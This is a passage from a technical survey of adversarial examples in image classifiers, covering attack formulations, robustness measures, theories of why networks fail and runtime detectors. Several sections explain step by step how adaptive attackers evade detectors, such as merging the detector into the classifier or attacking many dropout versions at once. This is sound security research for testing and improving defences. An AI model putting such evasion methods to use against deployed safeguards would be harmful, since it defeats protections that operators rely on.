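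The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, instead of the most damaging change within a fixed budget. In the ℓ2 version, which *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) gives in full, the attacker minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max(max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

Z denotes the network's scores before conversion to probabilities, and t is the wrong label the attacker wants. The first term keeps the change small. The second measures how far the target's score is below the highest other score. If "cat" scores 3.0 and the target "dog" scores 2.2, f is 0.8, and it reaches zero when the two scores are equal. With κ above zero, the search continues until "dog" leads by κ, which gives a more confident mistake. The attacker searches over w, writing each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) so that it always lies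 between 0 and 1.

The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the attack leaves the label unchanged, and if it is too large, the attack changes the input more than necessary. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a search over c to find the closest adversarial example. For the ℓ∞ version, Carlini and Wagner penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold as the search went on. Simply replacing the ℓ2 term with the ℓ∞ norm had given very poor results, because that norm penalises only the largest change and the search kept switching between two bad solutions.

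The attack is slower than FGSM, but it is useful for measuring how far each image is from failure. Its loss can also be used within PGD to check results from the ordinary loss. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained networks, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one network whose training had concentrated on the most harmful of several random disturbances. Its accuracy was 41.79% under 10-step PGD, 33.45% under 20-step PGD and zero under a 20-step Carlini–Wagner attack, possibly because the ordinary loss has a gradient close to zero when a network is very confident, while the difference between two raw scores does not flatten in this way.

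All three attacks require the network's gradients. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a black-box attacker can estimate the gradient from the scores the network returns or, if it returns only labels, move step by step along the boundary between two classes. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per adversarial example.

### How often and how easily a network fails

Robust accuracy gives one figure for one budget. It does not distinguish a network that fails at the edge of the budget from one that fails after the slightest touch. Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues proposed two measures in 2016 that together make this distinction. Let ρ(x) be the size of the smallest change, in the ℓ∞ norm, that alters the network's answer on x. Then

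adversarial frequency = the probability that ρ(x) ≤ ε, and

adversarial severity = the average of ρ(x) over the inputs for which ρ(x) ≤ ε.

A low frequency is good because it means few inputs have an adversarial example within the budget. A high severity is also good, despite the name, because it means the attacker needs larger changes.

Suppose a tester has ten images and a budget of 8 levels. Four images fail within the budget, at distances of 2, 2, 7 and 7, so the frequency is 40% and the severity, which is the average distance of the failures, is 4.5. If retraining stops the two images at 7 from failing, the frequency drops to 20%, but the severity drops to 2, which makes the network look easier to attack even though no image has become so. Severity is therefore informative only alongside frequency.

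Frequency is also not exactly one minus robust accuracy, because Bastani and colleagues compare each new answer with the network's original answer, not with the correct label. If a network labels a picture of a cat as a dog under every allowed change, it counts as robust on that picture, but robust accuracy counts the picture as wrong.

Calculating ρ(x) exactly is usually infeasible for a large network. An attack may miss the smallest change that works, so frequencies estimated from attacks tend to be too low. Bastani and colleagues searched with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. Many networks are exactly linear in a small region around each input, which the method can search thoroughly, but it misses anything outside that region. They found that earlier attempts to improve robustness had overfitted to the attack that supplied the training examples.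 A network may resist that attack better without becoming much more robust to others, so the test should include attacks that the developers did not train against.

### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

All the measures so far assume an opponent who looks for the worst change. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the answer stays correct when the change is random. For an input x with correct label y, Zhang and colleagues define it as

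PR(x, γ) = the probability that f(x + δ) gives y,

where δ is a random disturbance drawn from a stated distribution with radius γ. They average it over the test images that the network classifies correctly to begin with.

The same network can score well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.85% clean accuracy had a probabilistic robustness of 97.64% under uniform noise of radius 0.03, which is close to 8/255. Its robust accuracy was zero under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. This can happen because, as in the linear example, random changes mostly cancel out while deliberate ones add up.

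An average can also hide images whose labels are less stable. Of the images that the ordinary network classified correctly, 89.82% kept their label in at least 99% of random trials, while the remaining 10% or so changed label in more than 1% of trials. The score also depends on the type of noise. At a radius of 0.12, the network scored 47.07% with uniform noise and 30.6% with Gaussian noise.

A network with worst-case robustness tends to have probabilistic robustness too, but the reverse does not hold. A network trained on uniform noise scored 99.12% on noise at radius 0.03 but had zero accuracy under AutoAttack. A network trained against PGD scored 99.63% on noise and kept 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, though its clean accuracy was lower, at 83.83%.

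Zhang and colleagues argue that the probabilistic measure is more practical because many applications need only keep the risk below an acceptable level. That is reasonable for sensor noise, but not for an attacker who can choose the disturbance. Even for accidental errors, the assumed noise has to resemble the real disturbance, and independent changes to each pixel don't look much like fog or glare. The number of trials also limits how low a failure rate a test can establish. If 10,000 random trials on an image produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, and only for that type of noise.

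### Failures that a small budget misses

Some errors have no original picture from which to measure a change. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated images that networks trained on handwritten digits or ImageNet would assign to a chosen class. They used gradients or an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random variations of a picture and keeps those that raise the network's confidence. Many of the images were meaningless to people, but the networks classified them with more than 99% confidence. One network labelled what looked like television static as a lion.

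Strictly, these images are not adversarial examples, because they are not altered versions of real pictures and have no correct class. Measuring robust accuracy or probabilistic robustness would not reveal the problem, since both start from ordinary test images. An assessor needs a separate test with inputs that belong to no class. The results also weaken the case for accepting only confident answers as a safeguard. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those mistakes.

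Melis, Demontis and colleagues examined the vision system of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects. A deep network turns each camera image into a list of features, and a simpler classifier uses them to name the object. The team calculated gradients through both parts and found that barely visible changes to an image could make the system name the wrong object. They also confined the changes to a small area of the image, to imitate a sticker on the object. They made all these changes to stored images and acknowledged the lack of physical adversarial examples as a limitation, so the tests did not show whether a printed sticker would still work as the robot moved and the light changed.

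## Explaining why adversarial examples exist

Tests can show that a network fails without revealing the cause, which affects what an assessor should expect of a defence. A better design might remove a quirk of one network, but if attacks exploit patterns in the training images, other networks trained on those images will probably share the weakness. Serban and colleagues found no universally accepted explanation in 2020, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that there is still no consensus.

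### Linearity

The earliest explanation was that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of input space that random sampling almost never reaches. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this in 2014. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. In their account, thousands of tiny changes to an input add up because they push the score the same way, as in the linear classifier worked through earlier.

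On this view, the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches, so an attack on one network should often work on another. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits on a deep network and gave them to two simpler models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only about inputs close to a learned template. When a digit fooled both the deep network and the simpler model, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time for the linear classifier and 54.3% of the time for the RBF network. A random choice among the nine wrong digits would match about 11% of the time. The deep network's mistakes therefore look a lot like a linear model's, though the RBF network's agreement shows that linearity may not fully explain them.

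Later work has weakened the linearity explanation. Under its strict version, an image and its adversarial version should share one of the small regions in which a network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they did not, and that the network was less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. A network can still be nearly linear along a path that crosses many regions, so this finding counts more against the strict version than against the idea that small changes add up. Salvatore and colleagues also point out that many-step attacks beat single-step ones. Many-step attacks would have no such advantage if networks were linear throughout.

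Linearity is not sufficient to cause adversarial examples either. Serban and colleagues describe a rival theory, boundary tilting, whose proponents showed that linear models can be insensitive to adversarial examples. They attributed the examples to overfitting, which tilts the boundary between classes so that it lies close to the data in directions where the data hardly vary.

### Non-robust features

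In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) look for the cause in the data instead. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image.

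Suppose the average is 0.3 and the attacker can shift f by 0.5 on any image. Under attack the average falls to −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong class. The feature is therefore useful but non-robust. Ordinary training still relies on it because it improves clean accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether real photographs contain such features:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 training images.
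2. For each training image they picked a target class at random and used PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to push the network towards that class.
3. They labelled the altered image with the target class. To a person, most of the resulting images look mislabelled, such as a clear picture of a cat labelled "truck".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered test images with correct labels.

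The new network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for random guessing. Since the visible content of its training images was almost unrelated to their labels, it must have learned mainly from the adversarial changes.

In a harder version, each class received the label of the next class on the list, so every picture of a cat was labelled "deer". A network that learned from visible content would label ordinary cats as deer and get nearly everything wrong, but the new network still scored 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the scores for the two versions of the experiment were 87.9% and 64.4%. The result held up when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, with scores of 62.0% and 33.4%.

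It also counts against boundary tilting, because overfitting to accidents of the training set would not teach a second network anything about new images.

### Replies to the experiment

Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, published several replies alongside the original findings. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the altered images also contained faint traces of robust features from the target class. Goh found that this leakage could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version. Leakage is less likely to explain the result in the harder version, where the robust features point strongly to the wrong class.

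Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fooled one network but not separately trained copies of it. When Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on such examples, accuracy was 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with shifted ones, about the same as guessing. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit accidents of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one cause.

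Crawford and colleagues measured how common these "bugs" are. They ran each successful attack on four copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, and scored how far the copies' average output moved. A score of 1 means it moved as far as it does between real images of the two classes. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1, meaning they barely changed the copies' average output.

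| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary network | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not given |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 32/255 | not given | not given | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly all successful PGD attacks on an ordinary network use features that its copies also rely on. Bugs matter at smaller budgets. They also make up over a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network, though far fewer attacks succeed against it. The shares also depend on the attack, because PGD tends to find shared features while Nakkiran's method is designed to find bugs.

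Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well. They rebuilt the training images to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images raised robust accuracy from zero to 21.85% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but adversarial training reached 70.9%. Crawford and colleagues found a larger gap at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with 2.0% for ordinary training on the rebuilt images and 61.6% for adversarial training.

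According to Crawford and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took this kind of gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough. Their own measurements suggest that the gap arose because the network trained on rebuilt images had gone back to using non-robust features. This fits the idea in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that many non-robust features are small parts of robust ones, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, nobody can simply filter them out of a dataset.

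### High dimensions

Another group of explanations starts from geometry. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) describes an artificial task in which a classifier has to determine which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point is on. The task is easy to solve perfectly, since measuring a point's distance from the centre is enough.

If the classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong and the errors form one round cap, then in three dimensions half of all points on the sphere are within a distance of 1.27 of an error. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, half are within about 0.04, although the outer sphere is 0.3 away. A round cap is the best case for the classifier, because errors in any other shape would be closer to more points. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument from spheres to pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its bounds hold for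 any shape of boundary between the classes, provided that a class takes up enough of the space.

The argument does not show that robust classifiers are impossible. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents a nearly perfect robust classifier for the two spheres, but notes that standard networks are extremely hard to make robust on them in high dimensions. Real photographs also occupy a tiny, structured part of the space, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the geometry probably does not explain practical cases by itself.

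Dimension still seems to matter in practice. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared image sets that differ in resolution. The classes were too tightly clustered to meet the assumptions of the impossibility results, but vulnerability grew with resolution. On one set, the average squared adversarial change per pixel value fell about fifteenfold as the resolution setting rose from 64 to 400. It remains open whether the cause is high-dimensional space itself, the structure of real images or the way networks learn.

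Salvatore and colleagues have a more specific proposal, which is that the trouble comes from the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network was at least 90% confident that it saw, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and counted the directions in which the resulting images varied. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the variances in each direction, their count is

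(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

which gives 3 for images that vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others. Real CIFAR-10 pictures of one class scored about 10. The images that an ordinary network confidently accepted scored about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and most of them looked like static. A region that fills nearly the whole space is close to every picture, including pictures of other things.

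Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller regions. The best still scored about 250, far above the score for real pictures. The link between robustness and region size is a correlation, and none of the networks had been trained directly to shrink its regions. If adversarial training produces both robustness and smaller regions, shrinking the regions by another method might not improve robustness.

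### Too little data

A robust classifier may also need more training data than an accurate one. Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for an artificial task with two overlapping clouds of points. According to Ilyas and colleagues' summary, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier for this task, but the number needed for a robust one grows with the square root of the dimension. For 3,072 dimensions the square root is about 55, but the result describes a rate of growth in an idealised model and is not an estimate for photographs.

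The linear sum helps to explain the difference. Weights learned from one example contain a small random error for every input value. These errors mostly cancel out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change each input value in the direction that makes the errors add up. Training on more examples reduces the errors by averaging them.

The explanation that networks have too little training data is compatible with the existence of non-robust features. A network that has to ignore these features gets less information from each picture and so needs more pictures. Salvatore and colleagues take the success of adding artificially generated images to adversarial training as support for the lack-of-data explanation. But a lack of data alone does not explain why a new network can learn to classify clean pictures from adversarial changes.

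### Superposition

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features cannot all be at right angles to one another, so activating one slightly activates others. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

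*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that the vulnerability of a very small network closely followed the number of features it stored per dimension, but left open how much this explains adversarial examples in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

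Superposition did not fully predict how vulnerable a network was to adversarial examples. Vulnerability dipped when networks stored features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted. The arrangement of features evidently matters as well as their number.

The evidence for ImageNet networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition in them, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's internal activity as a small number of active features. The autoencoder reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests that these networks have less superposition. They could not change superposition in these networks to test whether robustness also changed.

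Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) provide a sharper test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a paper presented at a 2026 conference. In an artificial task, they could calculate the best attack from the arrangement of features. The attacks that PGD found pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded.

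They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. With two dimensions for ten CIFAR-10 classes, interference between the classes had a correlation of 0.89 with an attack's side effects on the other classes. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. The two-dimensional network, which gave the strongest result, had a clean accuracy of just 58.7%, too low for practical use. Without a narrow layer, strong weight decay, a common way of keeping weights small, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 by reducing the network's effective dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary.

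### Why attacks transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that attacks transfer between networks because the networks learn similar weights, while Ilyas and colleagues argue that it is because they learn the same non-robust features. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images, the designs that learned most from the images were also the ones that attacks on the original network fooled most often.

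Stevinson and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the way networks arrange their features. They trained pairs of networks on artificial data from different random starting points. When the inputs were independent, the two networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one to the other. When strong correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. Bugs, as Crawford and colleagues define them, hardly transfer.

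A substitute network trained on similar data therefore helps a black-box attacker, so keeping the weights secret is weak protection. But an attack that works on the substitute may still fail on the target. Most of the sign attacks on commercial cars failed to transfer, perhaps partly because the cars' networks had learned from different data.

### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations can be true of the same network. The explanations based on linearity, non-robust features and superposition all involve small changes that add up, but they differ on what is being added. Gorton and Lewis can even account for the mislabelled-image experiment by supposing that adversarial changes contain interfering combinations of useful features.

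The two explanations disagree mainly about the remedy. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a feature is brittle because of the data and the kinds of change an attacker may make, so giving the network more room to store features does little unless training also penalises brittle ones. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature could be robust if the network stored it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, so a network with more room should be more robust. The experiments so far cannot show which explanation is right for full-size networks, because the narrow layer controls superposition only near the output.

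Only the strongest geometric explanation looks clearly wrong. It holds that every accurate classifier must be fragile, but networks have reached a reported robust accuracy of about 75% on CIFAR-10.

### What each explanation advises

| Explanation | Detectable traces? | Does more data help? | Is a design change enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Not predicted | Not by itself | Possibly, with less linear units |
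| Non-robust features | Few, since the signals are real | Only with training that discourages them | No |
| Bugs of one network | Yes, they are unstable | Unclear | Partly |
| High dimensions | Not predicted | Slowly, by reducing errors | Lower resolution may help |
| Too little data | Not predicted | Yes, with robust training | No |
| Superposition | Yes, in internal activity | Not by itself | In toy networks |

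Attacks do leave traces, but the evidence comes from attackers who were not trying to hide them. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to attacked images. The changes returned 85.7% of the bugs to the correct label, while 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label. A detector that looks for labels that change under these transformations would therefore catch most bugs, which are rarer, but miss most ordinary PGD examples.

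Gorton and Lewis found that PGD raised the number of active features in a late layer from about 126 to 351, but FGSM raised it only to 128. An attacker who knew that a detector counted active features could try to keep the number down.

More data helps most when the training method makes use of it. If the geometric argument is even roughly right, improving clean accuracy alone increases robustness slowly. In the sphere example, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% increases the typical distance to an error only from 0.04 to 0.07.

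Design changes have a mixed record. The RBF network of Goodfellow and colleagues got 55.4% of attacked digits wrong, though with an average confidence of only 1.2% in those errors, and such networks generalise poorly. Sharpness-aware training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its own weights, reduced the share of bugs and raised robust accuracy at a budget of 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. At 8/255 its robust accuracy was 0.6%, no better than that of ordinary training. An assessor told that a new design has solved the problem should ask for results at the full budget, because a design that removes only the bugs can still score well at a small one.

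## Detecting adversarial inputs while the network runs

A network with known weaknesses may still be usable if another component detects the attacks. A detector only has to flag an altered image, which seems easier than classifying it correctly. Many researchers turned to detection around 2017 because attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly kept failing.

### Scores, thresholds and fallbacks

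A detector calculates a score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. Making the threshold more sensitive raises both rates.

A developer can set a detector's threshold using only ordinary inputs. To allow 5% false alarms, the developer scores 1,000 ordinary images and puts the threshold between the 50th and 51st highest scores. This threshold does not depend on which attacks the developer knows about. The developer can instead train the detector on examples of attacks, but it may then detect only those attacks and similar ones.

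The system also needs a rule for flagged inputs. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the system refuse to answer and pass the case to a fallback: a human reviewer for content moderation, a second proof of identity for a face-recognition gate, or a safe stop for a self-driving car. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) notes that the operator of an online service could also block clients who keep submitting suspicious inputs, which would stop an attacker who is still searching for one that works. Fallbacks can themselves be exploited, since a vandal with a sticker that reliably triggers a safe stop can halt traffic even if no car misreads a sign.

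### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues' detector is based on the idea that a picture contains more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the excess. It removes some of this detail and checks whether the network's output changes. One way to "squeeze" a picture is to reduce the number of levels for each colour value, for example from 256 to 32. Another is to smooth it, either by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours or by averaging similar patches from different parts of the picture.

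The score is the total difference between the class probabilities before and after squeezing:

score = Σᵢ |g(x)ᵢ − g(x_squeezed)ᵢ|.

The score runs from 0 to 2. If the network gives "truck" 0.9 and "cat" 0.1 for the original picture, but 0.2 and 0.8 for the squeezed version, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The best CIFAR-10 detector used the highest score from three squeezers and had a threshold of 1.14, so it would flag this picture.

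A squeezer has to suit the images. Handwritten digits are almost black and white, so reducing every pixel to pure black or white hardly affects the network's answers. A threshold of 0.0005 met the 5% false-alarm target, and this squeezer alone detected 90.3% of successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, an equally drastic reduction also ruins ordinary pictures, so the threshold had to rise to 1.9997, almost the maximum, and the detection rate fell to 1.3%.

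At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the combined detectors caught 98.2% of successful attacks on digits, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, averaged across attack types. On CIFAR-10, they caught at least 98% of each type of Carlini–Wagner attack but only 20.8% of FGSM attacks, even though FGSM is a much cruder method. This is probably because the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, which light processing easily undoes, while FGSM makes the largest change allowed.

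An attacker may be able to get past a feature-squeezing detector by making slightly larger changes to the input. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks readily got past the combined detector with little visible distortion. Xu and colleagues measured their detection rates against attackers unaware of the detector, and they acknowledged that its robustness to adaptive attackers needed more work.

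### Density and uncertainty

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assume that adversarial images lie outside the region that real images occupy, and they use two scores to detect them.

The first, density, measures how close an image is to the training images of the class that the network has chosen. It compares them by φ, the list of features in the network's last hidden layer:

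K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

where the sum covers the training images xᵢ of that class and σ sets how quickly their influence fades. With σ = 1, a training image at a distance of 0.5 adds 0.78 to the density, and one at a distance of 3 adds about 0.0001. If the network labels an image "cat" but the image is far from every training cat, its density is close to zero.

The second score, uncertainty, uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. The detector runs the image through the network 50 times with different units off and measures the variance of the outputs. If the probability of "cat" is 0.9 every time, the variance is zero, but if it is 0.9 in half the runs and 0.1 in the other half, the variance is 0.16 (the mean of the squares, 0.41, minus the square of the mean, 0.25).

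The two scores work best on different attacks. When an attack on CIFAR-10 stopped as soon as the label changed, uncertainty rose for 83.4% of the images and density fell for 76.4%. When the attack continued well beyond that point, density fell for 98.8% of the images but uncertainty rose for only 4.0%, because the wrong answer had become very stable. Feinman and colleagues therefore combined the scores in a simple classifier trained on examples of the attacks.

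The combined detector was scored by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a random non-adversarial one. Guessing gives 50%. The detector reached 92.6% on handwritten digits, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on photographs of house numbers. The non-adversarial images included noisy ones, which makes the test harder. But this measure averages over all thresholds, so two detectors with the same area can catch very different shares of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

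### A detector subnetwork

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier as usual, made an adversarial version of every training image and froze the classifier's weights. They then attached a second, small network to one of the classifier's inner layers and trained it to output the probability that an input was adversarial.

On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for those that cut it below 10%. Guessing would score 50%, because half of the test images were adversarial. A detector trained on a many-step attack also detected FGSM attacks, but one trained on FGSM did not reliably detect the many-step attack. By January 2026, activation probes, which are small classifiers that similarly read a language model's internal activity, were being used to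 detect misuse.

Metzen and colleagues also built an adaptive attack. Each step moves the image in the direction

(1 − λ) · sign(∇ₓL_classifier) + λ · sign(∇ₓL_detector).

The first term makes the classifier's answer worse, and the second makes the image look ordinary to the detector. With λ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector's accuracy fell almost to 50% while the classifier's was below 30%. Retraining the detector against such attacks, with new ones generated throughout training, kept its accuracy above 70% for every λ. The retrained detector was better but still weak, since an accuracy of 70% on this test could mean that it misses 30% of attacks and flags 30% of ordinary images.

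### How ten detectors failed

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten detectors from seven papers, including the subnetwork and both of Feinman's scores but not feature squeezing.

Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than expected against a stronger attack used by Carlini and Wagner, even when the attacker did not know that a detector was present. The subnetwork detector caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught only 81% of Carlini–Wagner attacks, with 28% false alarms.

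An attacker who knows the detector can merge it with the classifier into one function that has "adversarial" as an extra class. If m is the highest score among the ordinary classes and d is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the input, the extra class scores (d + 1) × m. With m = 10, a d of 0.3 gives the extra class 13, so "adversarial" wins, while a d of −0.3 gives it 7, so an ordinary class wins. The attacker then runs a standard attack on the merged function with a wrong ordinary class as the target. If the attack succeeds, the classifier gives the wrong answer and the detector doesn't flag the input.

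The table gives results for five of the detectors. The last column shows how much each detector increased the average ℓ2 change that an informed attacker needed.

| Detector | Images | Caught when the attacker is unaware | Change needed, without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | digits | 98.5% | 2.05, 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | digits | 98% | 2.05, 2.31 |
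| Subnetwork | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169, 0.227 |
| Density | digits | effective, no rate given | 2.05, 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | digits | 75% | 2.05, 3.68 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2, 1.1 |

The changes needed to beat the last two detectors on digits were close to visible. On CIFAR-10 every attack remained imperceptible.

Some detectors relied on quirks of the data. One looked for unusual patterns across the whole image and worked well on digits. Carlini and Wagner traced its success to the border of each picture, which is almost always black in real digits and slightly grey after an attack. An attacker can evade this detector by leaving the border unchanged, and the difference did not exist on CIFAR-10. Density-based detection failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of adversarial images had a higher density than the originals.

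The dropout uncertainty detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, and a less persistent tester might have declared it robust. They realised that the merged function was hard to optimise in this case, so they instead attacked many fixed versions of the network at once, each with different units switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. They consider this the only one of the ten detectors that they did not completely break, because it made the change needed to evade it on CIFAR-10 about five times larger.

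Keeping the detector secret would not have helped much. An attacker who trained a substitute model on separate data got past the extra-class detector 98% of the time. The attacker got past the dropout detector 90% of the time, or 98% with a 15% larger change to the input.

### Tramèr's reduction

A theorem gives a more general reason to doubt new detectors than the ten failures, which do not prove that the next one will fail. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows how to turn any robust detector into a robust classifier for attacks half as large.

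Suppose a system consists of a classifier and a detector. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either flags or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr builds a new classifier that never refuses to answer:

1. Run the system on the received image x′. If the system accepts x′, return its label.
2. If the system flags x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.

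Suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to make x′. The search in step 2 will find an image, because the system accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x′. The search may find a different image first, but that image is also within ε/2 of x′, so it is within ε of x. The system correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of x, so the new classifier's answer is correct whether it comes from step 1 or step 2.

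With ε = 8/255, the attacker may move each pixel value by up to 4 levels and the search by up to another 4, so the total change stays within the 8 levels that the detector covers. Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector flags every input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2, so it also flags ordinary images close to a boundary between classes.

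Under the theorem, detectors could still handle changes twice as large as classifiers can. The classifier built from the detector may also be far too slow to run, because searching every image in a region is intractable for a deep network. A fast and robust detector could therefore exist in principle even if no fast and robust classifier does. Tramèr doubts that this slowness makes the breakthrough more believable, because robust classifiers seem to be short of data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. The theorem does not apply directly to patches on road signs, because it requires a proper measure of distance, and the usual measure of a sticker, its size in pixels, is not one.

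The main practical use of Tramèr's result is to check whether a detector's claimed performance is plausible. An assessor subtracts the classifier's ordinary error rate, the detector's false-alarm rate and its rate of missed attacks from 100%. This gives a lower bound on the robust accuracy that the developers are implicitly claiming at half the detector's perturbation budget, which should not greatly exceed the best known robust accuracy at that smaller budget. For one CIFAR-10 detector with an ℓ2 budget of 4, the bound was 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56%, but the best classifier that Tramèr knew of at a budget of 2 had a robust accuracy of 10%.

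Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any then known. Feature squeezing implied 67% robust accuracy on ImageNet, where the best known figure was 54%. Feinman's detector implied 43% on CIFAR-10, where the best was 36%. Most of the 14 teams had tested only fixed attacks. Certified systems, whose figures come from proofs, fit the theorem much better. A certified detector from 2021 reached 37% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the best certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

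The same check works with newer figures. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. A detector claimed to reach 90% at 16/255 would therefore imply a major advance in classification, and its developers should be able to explain what made that advance possible.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

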